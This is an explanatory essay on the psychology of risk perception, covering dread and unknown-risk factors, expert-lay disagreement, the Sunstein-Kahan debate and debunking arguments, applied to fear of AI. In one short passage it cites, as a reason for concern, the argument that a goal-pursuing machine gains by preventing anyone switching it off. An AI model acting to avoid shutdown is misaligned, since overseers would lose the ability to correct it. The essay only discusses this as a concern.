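# Telling heuristic dread from warranted concern in judgments of AI risk

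## How people judge hazards: the dread and unknown-risk factors

Risk perception is the branch of psychology that studies how people judge dangers, from power mowers and cigarettes to nuclear reactors, and how closely their judgments match records of harm. The field developed in the 1970s, when public opposition to nuclear power and other new technologies puzzled engineers who had calculated that the danger was low. Researchers found that the hazards ordinary people call riskiest are often not the ones that kill the most people. People's judgments depend on how controllable a hazard seems, how many people it could kill at once and how unfamiliar it is.

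Artificial intelligence (AI) raises the same puzzle. People fear it for many reasons, including lost jobs, fraud, new weapons and the possibility that humans will lose control of very capable systems. Someone who fears AI may be responding to evidence about what it does and is likely to do, or to the fact that it seems new, hard to understand and outside their control. People can also feel calm about AI for reasons that have little to do with evidence.

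A heuristic is a mental shortcut that often works but produces predictable errors in some conditions. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives the example of availability, in which people judge an event likely if they can easily recall or imagine instances of it. This shortcut often gives a sensible answer because common events are usually easier to recall than rare ones. It misleads when something other than frequency makes an event memorable, such as a recent disaster or a frightening film.

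Heuristic dread is concern whose level depends on how a hazard feels, and which would stay much the same if the evidence were different. Warranted concern is proportionate to the evidence about probability and harm, given values the person can defend. Suppose two people living below a dam both put the chance that it will fail in the next ten years at 1 in 100. One has read the inspection reports, and the other has always hated the sight of the wall. Nobody could tell which person's concern was warranted until a new inspection found a crack, or found the dam sounder than expected, and only one of them changed their mind.

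People's values also affect how much a hazard worries them. Someone may hold that one disaster killing a thousand people is worse than a thousand separate deaths, because it also destroys a community. That person will worry about dams more than the average death toll suggests, without being wrong about any fact.

Heuristics can produce too little concern as easily as too much. *Facts vs. Fears* cites 1962 work by Kates, who found that people on flood plains treated recent floods as the upper limit of what they needed to worry about. In an experiment by Slovic and colleagues, students looked at a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start and estimated the share of failures each caused. With the full diagram, they assigned about 8 percent of failures to "all other problems". Another group, whose diagram left out three of the main branches, should have raised that share to about 47 percent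 but only doubled it. Professional mechanics with an average of about 15 years' experience did almost as badly.

### From accident statistics to questionnaires

The research began in 1969, when the engineer Chauncey Starr used existing statistics, rather than people's opinions, to study how safe a technology has to be before society accepts it. According to Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, Starr assumed that society had already reached a nearly optimal balance between the risks and benefits of each activity by trial and error, so current figures would reveal what people will accept. From data on several industries and activities, he concluded that the risk people accept rises roughly with the cube of the benefit, so an activity with twice the benefit may carry about eight times the risk. He also concluded that the public will accept risks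 from voluntary activities, such as skiing, roughly 1,000 times greater than those it tolerates from involuntary hazards, such as food preservatives, that bring the same benefit.

All of this assumes that current risks are acceptable because they exist. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and two colleagues doubted that assumption, and in *How Safe is Safe Enough?* (1978) they asked people directly. About half of the respondents' judgments were that an activity should be safer, and only 40 percent were that its risk was about right. People may ask for more safety than they would pay for, but these answers are hard to reconcile with the idea that society had already reached the balance its members wanted.

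Later questionnaire studies only partly supported Starr's emphasis on choice, suggesting that familiarity, control, catastrophic potential, fairness and the state of knowledge also affect which risks people accept. The link between risk acceptance and benefits was weak in a 1978 study, and it disappeared when Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated that study with 75 Americans recruited online in 2013 (*What makes risk acceptable?*, 2016).

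### How a psychometric study works

Fischhoff and colleagues' questionnaire became the model for the psychometric paradigm, a research method in which people rate many hazards on many characteristics and researchers use statistics to reduce the ratings to a few underlying factors.

Participants rank a list of activities and technologies by risk, thinking of the chance of dying as a consequence of each. The 1978 study used 30 items, including bicycles, handguns, surgery, pesticides, vaccinations and nuclear power. Participants give the least risky item a score of 10 and score the others relative to it, with no upper limit, so an item that seems twice as risky gets 20. In the 1978 study and its replication, a separate group scored benefits in the same way.

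Participants then rate every hazard on seven-point scales, each describing one quality of the risk. The nine original scales appear below, with the average ratings that Fox-Glassman and Weber obtained for nuclear power and for medical X-rays.

| Quality of the risk | 1 means | 7 means | Nuclear power | X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntariness | voluntary | involuntary | 5.08 | 3.86 |
| Timing of harm | immediate | delayed | 4.39 | 5.74 |
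| Knowledge among those exposed | known precisely | not known | 3.59 | 3.89 |
| Knowledge in science | known precisely | not known | 2.47 | 2.32 |
| Personal control | uncontrollable | controllable | 2.19 | 3.52 |
| Newness | new | old | 3.73 | 4.90 |
| Deaths at one time | one by one | large numbers at once | 5.97 | 2.01 |
| Gut reaction | people think about it calmly | people dread it | 5.28 | 2.49 |
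| Severity of a mishap | certain not to be fatal | certain to be fatal | 5.71 | 3.19 |

Nuclear power and X-rays both expose people to radiation, and respondents thought science understood them about equally well. The large differences are in the last three rows of the table. On the open-ended risk scale, nuclear power scored 64 and X-rays scored 20.

The researchers average the ratings across people, so that each hazard has one number per scale. The rest of the analysis describes hazards rather than individuals, and there can appear to be more agreement in the averages than there is within any one person's answers. The researchers then use factor analysis, a statistical method, to find which scales go together. People who rate nine qualities may be expressing nine separate opinions about a hazard, or two or three opinions several times over.

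An invented example with three hazards and four scales shows the arithmetic. Here a higher number always means more of the quality.

| Hazard | Dreaded | Kills many at once | New | Unknown to science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stepladder | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Large dam | 6 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| New pesticide | 4 | 3 | 6 | 6 |

The numbers in the first two columns rise and fall together. The usual measure of this is the correlation coefficient, which is 1 when the paired values lie exactly on a rising straight line, −1 when they lie exactly on a falling one, and 0 when a straight line doesn't help predict one column from the other. "Dreaded" and "kills many at once" correlate at 0.98, as do "new" and "unknown to science". Correlations between a column in one pair and a column in the other are close to zero, between −0.19 and 0.19, so the four columns carry only about two columns' worth of information.

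Factor analysis replaces the original columns with a smaller number of new variables, called factors, while losing as little information as possible. Each factor is a weighted combination of the scales. A scale's loading is its correlation with a factor, and the loadings show what the factor consists of. In the example, "dreaded" and "kills many at once" have loadings above 0.99 on one factor and within 0.1 of zero on the other, while the remaining two scales show the reverse. (These figures assume that the analyst has rotated the factors, which means turning the axes until each scale belongs as clearly as possible to one factor.) The analysis produces only the loadings, and the researcher chooses the names "dread" and "unknown" after looking at them.

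Each hazard now gets a position on each factor. A simple way to find it is to rescale every column to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then average the two columns that belong together. The stepladder scores −0.9 on dread and −0.7 on unknown, the dam 1.0 and −0.5, and the pesticide −0.1 and 1.1. When the hazards are plotted at these positions, the distance between them shows how much their perceived character differs. With only three hazards, two factors will always account for all the variation, because three points always lie on a flat sheet. That isn't guaranteed for thirty hazards on nine scales, so it was a real finding that two factors accounted for 80 percent of the variation in the 1978 averages.

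### What the two factors contain

The best-known version of the map appeared in Slovic's *Perception of Risk* (*Science*, 1987), which covered 81 hazards and 18 characteristics. Two factors again accounted for most of the pattern. Dread risk combines perceived lack of control, catastrophic potential, fatal consequences, unfair distribution of risks and benefits, and the feeling of dread itself. Nuclear weapons and nuclear power scored highest on it. Unknown risk is high for hazards judged to be unobservable, new, delayed in effect, and poorly understood by science and by those exposed. Chemical technologies scored especially high on this factor. Several studies have also found a third factor, the number of people exposed, but it has played a much smaller part in later work.

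Dread risk is the factor that matters most for what people want done about a hazard. Slovic and colleagues report that the higher a hazard scored on it, the higher lay people rated its risk, the more they wanted it reduced, and the stricter the regulation they wanted. In the 1978 data, the single scale for gut-level dread correlated with perceived risk at 0.64 across the 30 hazards.

The characteristics grouped under each factor have varied between studies. In 1978 the dread scale loaded almost equally on two factors, at 0.67 on the one that included newness and lack of knowledge and 0.60 on the one that included severity. The grouping was much cleaner in the data that Fox-Glassman and Weber collected 35 years later. There the dread factor had strong loadings for dread (0.90), lack of control (0.88) and catastrophic potential (0.85), and somewhat weaker ones for fatal consequences and involuntary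 exposure. The ranking of the 30 hazards by perceived risk had hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.83 between the two studies. This stability is striking because the samples were so different. One consisted of Oregon members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, and their husbands, and the other of online workers from across the country. The samples are too small to compare the factors precisely.

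In 1978, nuclear power scored very high on both factors. By 2013 it had fallen to tenth of the 30 hazards on unknown risk, but people still saw it as highly catastrophic and dreaded it greatly. A technology can apparently become familiar without becoming much less dreaded.

In the 2013 data, hazards with higher unknown-risk scores had *lower* perceived risk once the analysis controlled for dread. This is probably because the hazards whose effects people knew least about included food colouring, food preservatives and contraceptives, which few expect to be fatal, and because the unknown-risk factor in that study also covered non-fatal consequences, as well as delayed effects and ignorance. When the researchers analysed the nine scales separately, newer hazards did seem riskier, other things being equal, but the dread scale no longer made a significant contribution of its own. This does not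 show that dread is unimportant, because the scales overlap so heavily that thirty hazards are too few to separate their effects. The factor as a whole is therefore a safer guide than any single item in it.

The map also depends on the questions asked. Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky asked people how similar pairs of hazards were, instead of having them use ready-made rating scales. People judged homicide to be similar to war and terrorism, although its profile on the rating scales is very different from theirs. Johnson and Tversky suggested that such similarity could affect how people respond to new risks, and that the resemblance between nuclear power and nuclear war might underlie much of the argument over reactors. Slovic and colleagues concluded that there is "no universal cognitive map" of risk.

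### What experts and lay people meant by "risk"

The most famous result of this research is how differently four groups ranked the risk of nuclear power. Members of the League of Women Voters and college students put it first among the 30 hazards, members of the Active Club (a business and community-service organisation) put it eighth, and professional risk assessors put it twentieth. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1979) note in *Rating the Risks* that the experts were more worried than the lay groups about some other hazards. They rated surgery, swimming, X-rays and ordinary electric power as riskier than the lay groups did, and police work and mountain climbing as much less risky.

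The researchers found technical estimates of yearly deaths for 25 of the hazards. The experts' average ratings followed these estimates so closely that the experts seemed to equate risk with deaths per year. Lay ratings were only moderately related to the estimates.

An obvious explanation is that lay people do not know how many people die from each cause. Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) tested this in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* by telling one group that motor vehicle accidents kill 50,000 Americans a year and asking them to estimate the deaths from 40 other causes. The group's average estimates correlated with the true figures at about 0.9 (on a logarithmic scale), so people broadly knew which causes were common and which were rare. But they overestimated deaths from rare causes and underestimated deaths from common ones. Their average estimate was 379 for botulism, which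 killed about 2 people a year, and 25,900 for heart disease, which killed about 738,000.

Lichtenstein and colleagues warned that the correlation did not imply much accuracy. The true frequencies differed by a factor of more than 800,000, and anyone who knows that cancer kills more people than lightning will do fairly well over such a range. Some of the errors matched news coverage, with heavily covered causes tending to get high estimates. Two American newspapers ran more than three times as many articles on accidents as on diseases, although diseases killed about 16 times as many people. Coverage may have shaped opinion, or editors may have printed what readers already cared about.

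Poor knowledge of death rates does not fully explain the gap, because lay people's ratings of risk also differed from their own estimates of deaths. Their death estimates were somewhat like the technical ones, but their risk ratings also took into account catastrophic potential and threats to future generations. *Rating the Risks* found that the League members' and students' risk ratings could be predicted almost perfectly from how dreaded a hazard was, how lethal a mishap would be, and how many deaths they expected in a normal year and in a disastrous one.

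The experts had filled in the nine scales too, and their average answers were much like everyone else's. They agreed that nuclear power was involuntary, catastrophic and dreaded, but their ratings of risk were unrelated to any of the nine qualities. So the two sides agreed on what nuclear power was like but disagreed about whether those qualities should count in a judgment of risk. To that extent they were disagreeing about the meaning of "risk", or about values, and more data on deaths would not have settled it.

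Part of the disagreement was factual, however. The researchers asked people how many deaths each hazard would cause if the coming year were a disastrous one. For nuclear power, almost 40 percent of respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths, and over a quarter expected at least 100,000. The Reactor Safety Study, an official assessment from 1975, had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths, with odds of about 2,000,000 to 1 against it in a given year for 100 reactors. The comparison is a little unfair to the public, because "prompt" excludes later deaths from cancer and the question asked how bad a disaster would be, regardless of how likely it was. Even so, an estimate of 100,000 deaths can be factually mistaken, unlike a stronger aversion to catastrophes than to ordinary accidents.

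The experts' figures were open to the same kind of doubt. A later official review concluded that the Reactor Safety Study had understated the uncertainty in its estimates, though the reviewers could not say by how much. Slovic and colleagues therefore declined to call the public's fear of nuclear power irrational or to say whether the public or the experts were more accurate. A meltdown is easy to imagine, which could raise the public's estimates, but the experts' calculations would omit any failure that engineers had not thought of.

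## What a high dread score shows, and when the cause of a belief counts against it

People who give a hazard a high dread score may be right, because some hazards really are deadly, catastrophic and hard to control.

Fox-Glassman and Weber's respondents rated commercial aviation 6.00 out of 7 for killing many people at once, 5.57 for how likely a mishap is to be fatal, and only 2.68 for control, meaning how far people can avoid death or serious injury "by personal skill or diligence". These ratings are sensible, because an airliner crash can kill hundreds of people and no passenger can prevent one by being careful. Respondents also gave aviation a higher dread rating than motor vehicles (4.49 against 2.56). Yet when some of them scored the risk of dying, they gave motor vehicles 50 and aviation 34, so they did not assume that the more dreaded activity was more dangerous.

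People can also get the factual items wrong. Between 1978 and 2013, the average rating of handguns moved 1.94 points towards "kills large numbers at once". Ratings of private flying, mountain climbing and skiing moved 1.4 to 2 points in the same direction. Fox-Glassman and Weber suggest that vivid news stories were partly responsible. They ran their survey in August 2013, a month after an airliner crashed short of the runway in San Francisco and shortly after a gunman in Florida killed several people. Most handgun deaths still happen one at a time, so the availability heuristic may well have affected people's answers to a factual question. Over the same period, the ratings of spray cans and pesticides moved the other way, by 1.26 and 0.94 points, after governments tightened regulation of both.

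Only one of the nine scales measures dread itself. Across the 30 hazards, it correlated at 0.75 with how fatal a mishap would be, at 0.68 with catastrophic potential and at −0.70 with control. These correlations would look the same whether people dread a hazard because they believe it is deadly or the dread causes that belief. To show that dread has misled the public about a hazard, one therefore has to identify the false belief and give evidence against it.

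### Belief, value and feeling

How worried a person is depends on how likely they think the harm is, how much they think it matters, and how the thought of it makes them feel. The first two can go into a simple formula:

worry = probability × harm × value weight

Suppose an accident would kill 100 people. Ruth puts its chance at 1 percent, and she counts each death in a disaster as equal to five separate deaths because a disaster also destroys a community. Daniel puts the chance at 5 percent and counts every death once. Ruth's worry is 0.01 × 100 × 5 = 5, and Daniel's is 0.05 × 100 × 1 = 5, so a survey that asked only how worried they were would record the same answer for both. Maria also reports a 5, but she has never thought about the probability. She pictures the accident and it frightens her.

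Now suppose that engineers study the hazard and all three people accept the result.

| | Worry at first | If the chance is 1% | If the chance is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth (1%, weight 5) | 5 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Daniel (5%, weight 1) | 5 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Maria (goes by feeling) | 5 | 5 | 5 |

If the engineers find a chance of 1 percent, Daniel learns that his estimate was too high, and he worries less. Ruth and Maria worry as much as before, Ruth because she had estimated the probability correctly and Maria because her worry never depended on it. Someone whose concern doesn't change with new evidence may have expected that evidence, so we need a second, different result to tell Ruth and Maria apart.

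Ruth's weight of 5 can also be criticized, though no engineer can refute it. She may have counted the damage to the community twice, if her figure for the harm already included it. Or she may apply the weight to nuclear reactors but not to dams. If she applies it to every hazard that could kill as many people at once, she can more credibly claim that it reflects her values.

Maria may also have a defence. Sjöberg (2002), in *Perceived information technology risks and attitudes*, recalls that some Swedish opponents of nuclear power in the 1970s found a risk undesirable however small it was. He reports that people's judgments of risk generally depend more on how bad the consequences would be than on their probability, once the probability passes a quite low threshold. Sunstein (2002) uses the term "probability neglect" for cases where strong emotion makes people disregard the odds. But a person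 can also refuse on principle to accept any chance of a certain kind of disaster. That principle also rules out small chances of equal disasters from other sources, including whatever would replace the technology. If Maria accepts those chances without hesitation, her answer probably doesn't come from such a principle.

In the 2013 survey, a high risk rating did not necessarily mean that respondents wanted the hazard reduced. They rated handguns the riskiest of the 30 items, at 77, but on average they said the current level of risk was about acceptable. They rated motor vehicles at 50 and wanted them to be five to eight times safer. The handgun average may hide disagreement, since people who want much less risk and people who would accept more can cancel each other out. In 1978, people had mostly wanted the biggest reductions for the hazards they thought riskiest, with correlations of 0.66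 and 0.75 in two groups. In 2013 the correlations were 0.19 and 0.25, too weak to distinguish from chance.

### The dispute over whether dread is a mistake

Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, has made the best-known case that much public fear is mistaken. In *The Laws of Fear*, a review of Slovic's work, Sunstein (2001) concludes that people make many mistakes about risk and that good law will follow statistical evidence instead. On this view, the actual risk is usually what matters, not the perceived one.

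If governments devote their limited money and attention to the hazards people fear most, they will fail to save people who are dying from less frightening ones. Sunstein also thinks the public sometimes fears too little. In *Misfearing* (2006), he uses the title word both for fear without significant danger and for the neglect of serious risks.

Slovic concluded from his data, in *Perception of Risk*, that there is "wisdom as well as error" in public attitudes. Lay people sometimes lack information, but they also consider things that death counts leave out, such as fairness, and a society may reasonably care about those things. Officials who overrule the public because of death rates alone are therefore making a value judgment, even if they appear to be correcting a factual mistake.

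A defender of Sunstein could answer that the questionnaires don't show that these concerns cause people's fear. The researchers chose the scales, so a person already frightened of reactors may rate them as uncontrollable and catastrophic because those were the ratings available for expressing fear. Some of the disagreement was also factual, such as how many deaths to expect from a nuclear disaster, and caring about fairness doesn't make such an estimate more accurate.

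The third position grew out of a reply to Sunstein's 2005 book *Laws of Fear*, which proposed giving more authority over risk to experts whom politicians cannot easily influence. Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2005) objected in *Fear of Democracy* that his account leaves out culture. The lead author, law professor Dan Kahan, studies what he calls cultural cognition. *Cultural Evaluations of Risk* (2006) defines this as a disposition to adopt factual beliefs about an activity's risks that express how one's culture evaluates the activity. For example, people who think big industry makes society unequal readily believe that its waste is poisonous, while people who admire enterprise readily doubt it.

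If that is right, beliefs are harder to separate from values than the example of Ruth and Daniel suggests. Daniel's 5 percent may be his way of objecting to the company that runs the plant, and officials who reject the number as a mistake also reject that objection. Experts have worldviews too, so letting them decide doesn't remove the influence of culture. For these reasons, Kahan and Slovic argue that officials with a genuine commitment to democracy can't simply dismiss public perceptions as failures of reasoning.

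Sunstein replied that cultural cognition is itself a product of bounded rationality, the limits of time, information and attention that make people rely on shortcuts. People pick up beliefs from those around them, and their moral commitments influence their judgments of fact. He wrote that officials in a democracy must not neglect people's values but may ignore "people's errors of fact".

Ten years later, in the Cultural Cognition Project's *Is cultural cognition an instance of “bounded rationality”?*, Kahan acknowledged that Sunstein's reading had become the orthodox view in decision science. He still rejected it. His evidence included *Motivated Numeracy*, an experiment in which people read a table of data about gun control. The participants who were best with numbers divided more sharply along political lines than the others. If weak reasoning caused the division, the strongest reasoners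 should have agreed most. This is a good objection to the idea that people would converge if they thought harder. It gives less support to the claim that their beliefs are accurate, since people can use skill with numbers to defend a conclusion as well as to test it.

Sunstein concedes that values should count, and *Fear of Democracy* concedes that his programme has a respectable defence, because letting experts decide by weighing costs and benefits can keep the law out of divisive fights over whose vision of society it should endorse.

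Much of the quarrel is easier to settle once the parts of a person's worry are separated. Sunstein is right about Daniel's 5 percent, because it is an estimate and Daniel should give it up if the evidence points to 1 percent, whatever led him to it. Slovic is right about the weight Ruth gives the risk, which no death rate can refute. If Daniel accepts the lower figure but remains just as worried, as Kahan's account suggests he might, then his real objection was never about probability. He can then argue openly against the company, in terms other citizens can accept or reject.

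### How much dread explains

All of this assumes that dread strongly influences how people judge risks. Lennart Sjöberg, a psychologist at the Stockholm School of Economics, has spent much of his career disputing that. Early studies reported that ratings such as dread and newness explained 60 percent or more of the variance (the standard measure of spread) in perceived risk. Sjöberg replies that the figure is so high because researchers averaged many people's answers before analysing them. For individual answers, he puts the share at about 20 percent. In *Signed-up members of the at-risk register* (1996), he estimates that such ratings explain even less of the variance in how much people want a risk reduced, perhaps 15 percent.

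Averaging answers across people can raise the share of variance that dread explains, as an invented example shows. Suppose that dread produces differences between hazards with a variance of 1, and that everything peculiar to the individual respondent, such as bad memories or careless answers, adds a variance of 4. Dread then explains 1/(1 + 4), or 20 percent, of the variance in individual answers. If respondents' peculiarities are independent, averaging the answers of 16 people divides that part of the variance by 16, to 0.25. Dread now explains 1/(1 + 0.25), or 80 percent, of the variance in the averages, although no respondent has changed an answer. Sjöberg calls this effect a "statistical illusion" in *A Discussion of the Limitations of the Psychometric and Cultural Theory Approaches*.

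Bronfman, Cifuentes and colleagues (2007), in *Accounting for Variation in the Explanatory Power of the Psychometric Paradigm*, offer a partial answer to Sjöberg. They point out that most researchers who stopped averaging people's ratings also changed the question. The original studies asked why people rate nuclear power as riskier than bicycles, while many of the later ones asked why one person rates nuclear power as riskier than another person does. Dread might explain the first difference well and the second poorly. In a survey in Santiago, Chile, Bronfman and colleagues tested the two changes separately. Using individual answers instead of averages reduced how much the ratings explained, as Sjöberg had said, but looking at differences among people instead of differences among hazards reduced it by about the same amount.

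Other studies of individuals have been more favourable to the paradigm than Sjöberg. Marris, Langford and colleagues (1997) analysed the answers of 131 residents of Norwich, England, both as averages and person by person. People differed in how they rated the same quality of the same hazard, but most of the links between those qualities and perceived risk also held for individuals. *Participant-focused analysis* (2008) reports that the factors explain individual participants' judgments better than researchers had thought. Sjöberg had already criticised such optimistic readings. In *Are Received Risk Perception Models Alive and Well?* (2002), he examined two earlier papers and found the same low levels of explained variance as before. One paper used a very small convenience sample, and the other used a survey that few people had answered.

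Even 20 percent is not negligible in research on risk perception. According to Sjöberg, an older theory that traces perceived risk to people's cultural worldviews explains only 5 to 10 percent. But the 20 percent figure limits what anyone can infer from a high average. Dread may help explain why the public as a whole fears reactors more than bicycles, without being the reason any particular person worries about reactors.

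Sjöberg also thinks that dread is probably a consequence of perceived risk rather than its cause. A person who concludes from good evidence that something could kill thousands of people may come to dread it, and that dread is not a sign of bias. However, his own model of attitudes to nuclear waste explains perceived risk by a person's attitude to nuclear power, their specific fear of radiation, and how much they worry about risks in general. In that model the attitude comes before the judgment of risk, which is closer to what Sunstein would expect. The model fits Sjöberg's survey data, but this does not prove which came first, since models with the causal order reversed may fit about as well.

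Sjöberg argues in *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication* that researchers have not measured dread properly. They usually ask how people in general feel, so a respondent who is calm about nuclear power can truthfully answer that people dread it. He adds that newness has little effect, and that in some data the effect of dread disappears once the analysis includes what he calls Tampering with Nature, the sense that a technology interferes with the natural order.

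The nine qualities also do not always group together in the same way. *Public health crisis as a stress test* (2026) applied factor analysis to Americans' views of COVID-19, mpox and the vaccines against each. Catastrophic impact, fatal consequences and the feeling of dread grouped together in all four cases, as did the pair of being unknown to the public and unknown to scientists. But in two of the four, lack of control and involuntary exposure formed a separate, third factor. Some difference from the original studies is unsurprising, because they compared many hazards, whereas this analysis compared people's views of a single disease or vaccine. The difference still matters for AI because the possibility of losing control is central to many people's concern. A researcher who adds the items into one dread score could mistake a belief about control for a feeling of dread.

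### When the cause of a belief undermines it

Suppose that better measurements did show that dread causes a particular belief about risk. Would that be a reason to give up the belief? Philosophers have studied this under the name of debunking arguments. A debunking argument concludes that a belief is unjustified because its cause has nothing to do with whether it is true. Guy Kahane, in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (2011), sets out the general form, which has two premises:

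1. Some process explains why the person holds the belief.
2. That process is "off-track", meaning that it does not track the truth about the matter.

The conclusion is that the belief is unjustified. Kahane was writing about moral beliefs that may come from evolution, but the same form of argument can be applied to beliefs about reactors or AI.

The standard complaint is that such arguments commit the genetic fallacy, which is to reject a claim because of where it came from. An idea can have support that doesn't depend on its origin. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring shape of the benzene molecule came to him in a daydream about a snake seizing its own tail. Daydreams are a poor guide to chemistry, but that is no reason to doubt the ring, because chemists have since confirmed it in other ways.

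Sometimes, though, the cause of a belief is also its support. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, gives the example of believing that his friend Tom's new baby is a boy, partly because he remembers that the baby is named Owen, which is usually a boy's name. Telling him that he just believes it because of the name would be no objection, since the name is his evidence. But if he believed it only because he had been hoping for a boy, that would count against the belief, since he would have believed the same thing if Tom had had a girl.

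So the cause of a belief counts against it when that cause would probably have produced the belief whether or not it was true, and the person has no other good reason for holding it. If White later meets the boy, he has another good reason for his belief, and it no longer matters that he started out with a hope.

The first condition is a matter of degree, which can be expressed as a likelihood ratio, or how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose someone puts the chance that a new technology is dangerous at 10 percent, which is odds of 1 to 9, and then hears that a friend is afraid of it. If the friend is afraid of 80 percent of dangerous technologies and 40 percent of safe ones, the likelihood ratio is 80/40 = 2. Multiplying the odds by 2 gives 2 to 9, or about 18 percent. If the friend is afraid of 80 percent of both kinds, the ratio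 is 1 and the chance stays at 10 percent, because the friend's fear carries no information about whether the technology is dangerous.

The chance stays at 10 percent rather than falling to zero. Learning that a fear carries no information removes one reason to believe in the danger, but it is not evidence of safety. People who explain away a fear often conclude that there is no danger, even though they have only examined why someone is afraid, without examining the hazard.

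These arguments also apply to the people who make them. People generally see bias more easily in others than in themselves, and it is tempting to use the arguments only on opponents. Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, examines the common practice of rejecting what others report by attributing biases to them, and applies the same test to the person rejecting the reports. An engineer who attributes the neighbours' fear of a reactor to films about radiation should also ask whether a salary from the nuclear industry would have made them just as confident in an unsafe design.

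### Two attempts to debunk the fear of AI

People often argue that the fear of AI repeats an old story. In Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein*, a scientist makes a living creature that kills people he loves. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", artificial workers rebel and kill almost everyone. Čapek wrote it about 25 years before engineers built the first general-purpose electronic computers, so he cannot have been responding to evidence about them. According to this argument, people who now expect AI to turn on its makers took the idea from fiction, and would have done so however safe AI was.

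The dates show that the story is older than the technology, but not that it causes anyone's present belief. Better evidence would be that people who know such stories are more worried than otherwise similar people who don't, or that their worry stays the same whatever they learn about real systems. Many people who first met the idea in a film have other reasons by now. They may cite how existing systems behave in tests, or reason that a machine pursuing almost any goal will do better at it if nobody can switch it off. As with Kekulé's ring, the source of the idea doesn't determine whether those reasons are good.

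The claim that the old story is unconnected with the truth is also doubtful, at least for its general theme. Rulers have lost power to servants they made strong. The Mamluks were soldiers whom the sultans of Egypt had bought as slaves, and in 1250 they took the throne. Stories about this kind of danger may last partly because the danger is real. Soldiers have human ambitions, though, so their history supports only weak conclusions about software. The argument is much stronger against details that come only from fiction, such as a machine that wakes up one day and hates its makers. Someone who expects that, and can say only that it feels likely, would probably believe the same thing in a world where AI was harmless.

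Past alarms about technology can also serve as ordinary evidence. The online essay *Paranoia, Cognitive Biases, and Catastrophic Thought Patterns* recalls that the Luddites feared ruin from industrial machines, and that cloning, genetic engineering and early computers all brought dire warnings. Many of these alarms proved exaggerated. This record is evidence of how often such alarms come true, and it deserves some weight whatever the motives of the people who raised them. But a reader of the essay replied that societies have collapsed, including Rome and the Maya, and that the chance of collapse should not be confused with the chance of extinction. The record on extinction is bound to look reassuring, because no one would be left to report that a prediction of it had come true.

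The same essay offers a second debunking argument, that extreme fear of AI is a form of catastrophic thinking, the habit of fixing on the worst possible outcome. It links such fear to anxiety disorders, obsessive thoughts and paranoia, but it doesn't compare worried people with unworried ones, so the argument's first premise has no evidence behind it. The essay also describes some fears as rational, including fears of AI's effect on jobs and its military uses, and the fear of nuclear war during the Cold War. Yet anxious people worry about jobs and nuclear war too. The essay accepts these fears and rejects others because it judges that these have better evidence behind them, and psychology cannot defend that judgment.

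The essay also traces apocalyptic fear to negativity bias, the tendency to pay more attention to bad news than to good. It suggests that this bias evolved because ancestors who watched for predators were more likely to survive. If so, the bias has some connection with real danger. An animal that runs from every rustle will often run from the wind, but it will also run from the lion, and failing to run from a lion once is worse than running needlessly many times. Such an alarm has a likelihood ratio above 1, though perhaps not far above it. It is unclear how well an alarm that evolved for predators works on software, and it might miss slow or invisible dangers as easily as it exaggerates vivid ones.

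Researchers can test this charge by measuring how much each person worries about risks in general. Sjöberg did this for his nuclear waste model by averaging each person's ratings of several risks unrelated to radiation, a measure he calls general risk sensitivity. Some people worried about virtually everything and others about almost nothing. A researcher could do the same with AI. If a woman rates AI at 7 out of 7 but also gives 7 to food additives, lifts and tap water, the researcher learns little about how she views AI in particular. The same is true of a man who rates everything at 1, AI included. But if the woman gives the other risks a 2, something about AI has caught her attention, and the researcher can ask her what it is. She may mention a film or a safety report she has read.

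## How feelings raise or lower estimates of risk

Most people worry more about some hazards than about others that are just as dangerous. Psychologists have identified several mental shortcuts that could explain this, and some of them lead people to worry too little. Most of the experiments used nuclear power, chemicals, accidents or small sums of money, so they don't establish whether the same shortcuts affect what people think about AI.

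### The affect heuristic

Psychologists use the word "affect" for the feeling that something is good or bad. People who rely on the affect heuristic use that feeling to judge how risky or beneficial a thing is, instead of examining its dangers and its uses separately. Someone who dislikes pesticides will think they are dangerous and do little good, while someone who likes X-rays will think they are safe and useful.

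In surveys, people tend to rate hazards as less risky when they rate them as more beneficial. Actual risks and benefits probably don't follow this pattern, because people tend to ban or abandon activities that are both dangerous and useless, so the dangerous ones that remain usually bring some large benefit. Ali Alhakami and Paul Slovic found in 1994 that the inverse relation in people's ratings depended on whether a person liked the hazard overall.

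Their result could also arise if people asked about the risk of X-rays think carefully, subtract the benefit from the danger and report what is left. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, tested this explanation by making people answer quickly. Careful subtraction takes time, so time pressure should weaken the inverse relation if subtraction causes it and strengthen it if feelings do.

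Fifty-four psychology students in Western Australia rated 23 activities and technologies for risk and for benefit. One group had about five seconds for each rating, and the other took as long as they liked. The researchers checked whether students who saw more benefit in an item also saw less risk in it. The average correlation across items was −0.37 under time pressure and −0.12 without it. For alcoholic drinks, it was −0.71 under pressure and close to zero without it. The effect of time pressure was weaker when the researchers correlated each student's own ratings across the items. Those correlations averaged −0.45 under pressure and −0.33 without it, a difference on the border of statistical significance.

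In a second experiment, 213 students in Oregon read short texts about nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives. Depending on the group, the texts described only high risks, only low risks, only large benefits or only small ones. One text described the good safety record of nuclear power without discussing its advantages. Its readers lowered their average rating of the risk from 7.48 to 6.61 on a ten-point scale and raised their average rating of the benefits from 5.25 to 6.02. But across all the texts, the rating that a text was meant to change moved in the intended direction only half the time. When it did, the other rating moved in the predicted direction in 45 percent of cases and in the opposite direction in 23 percent.

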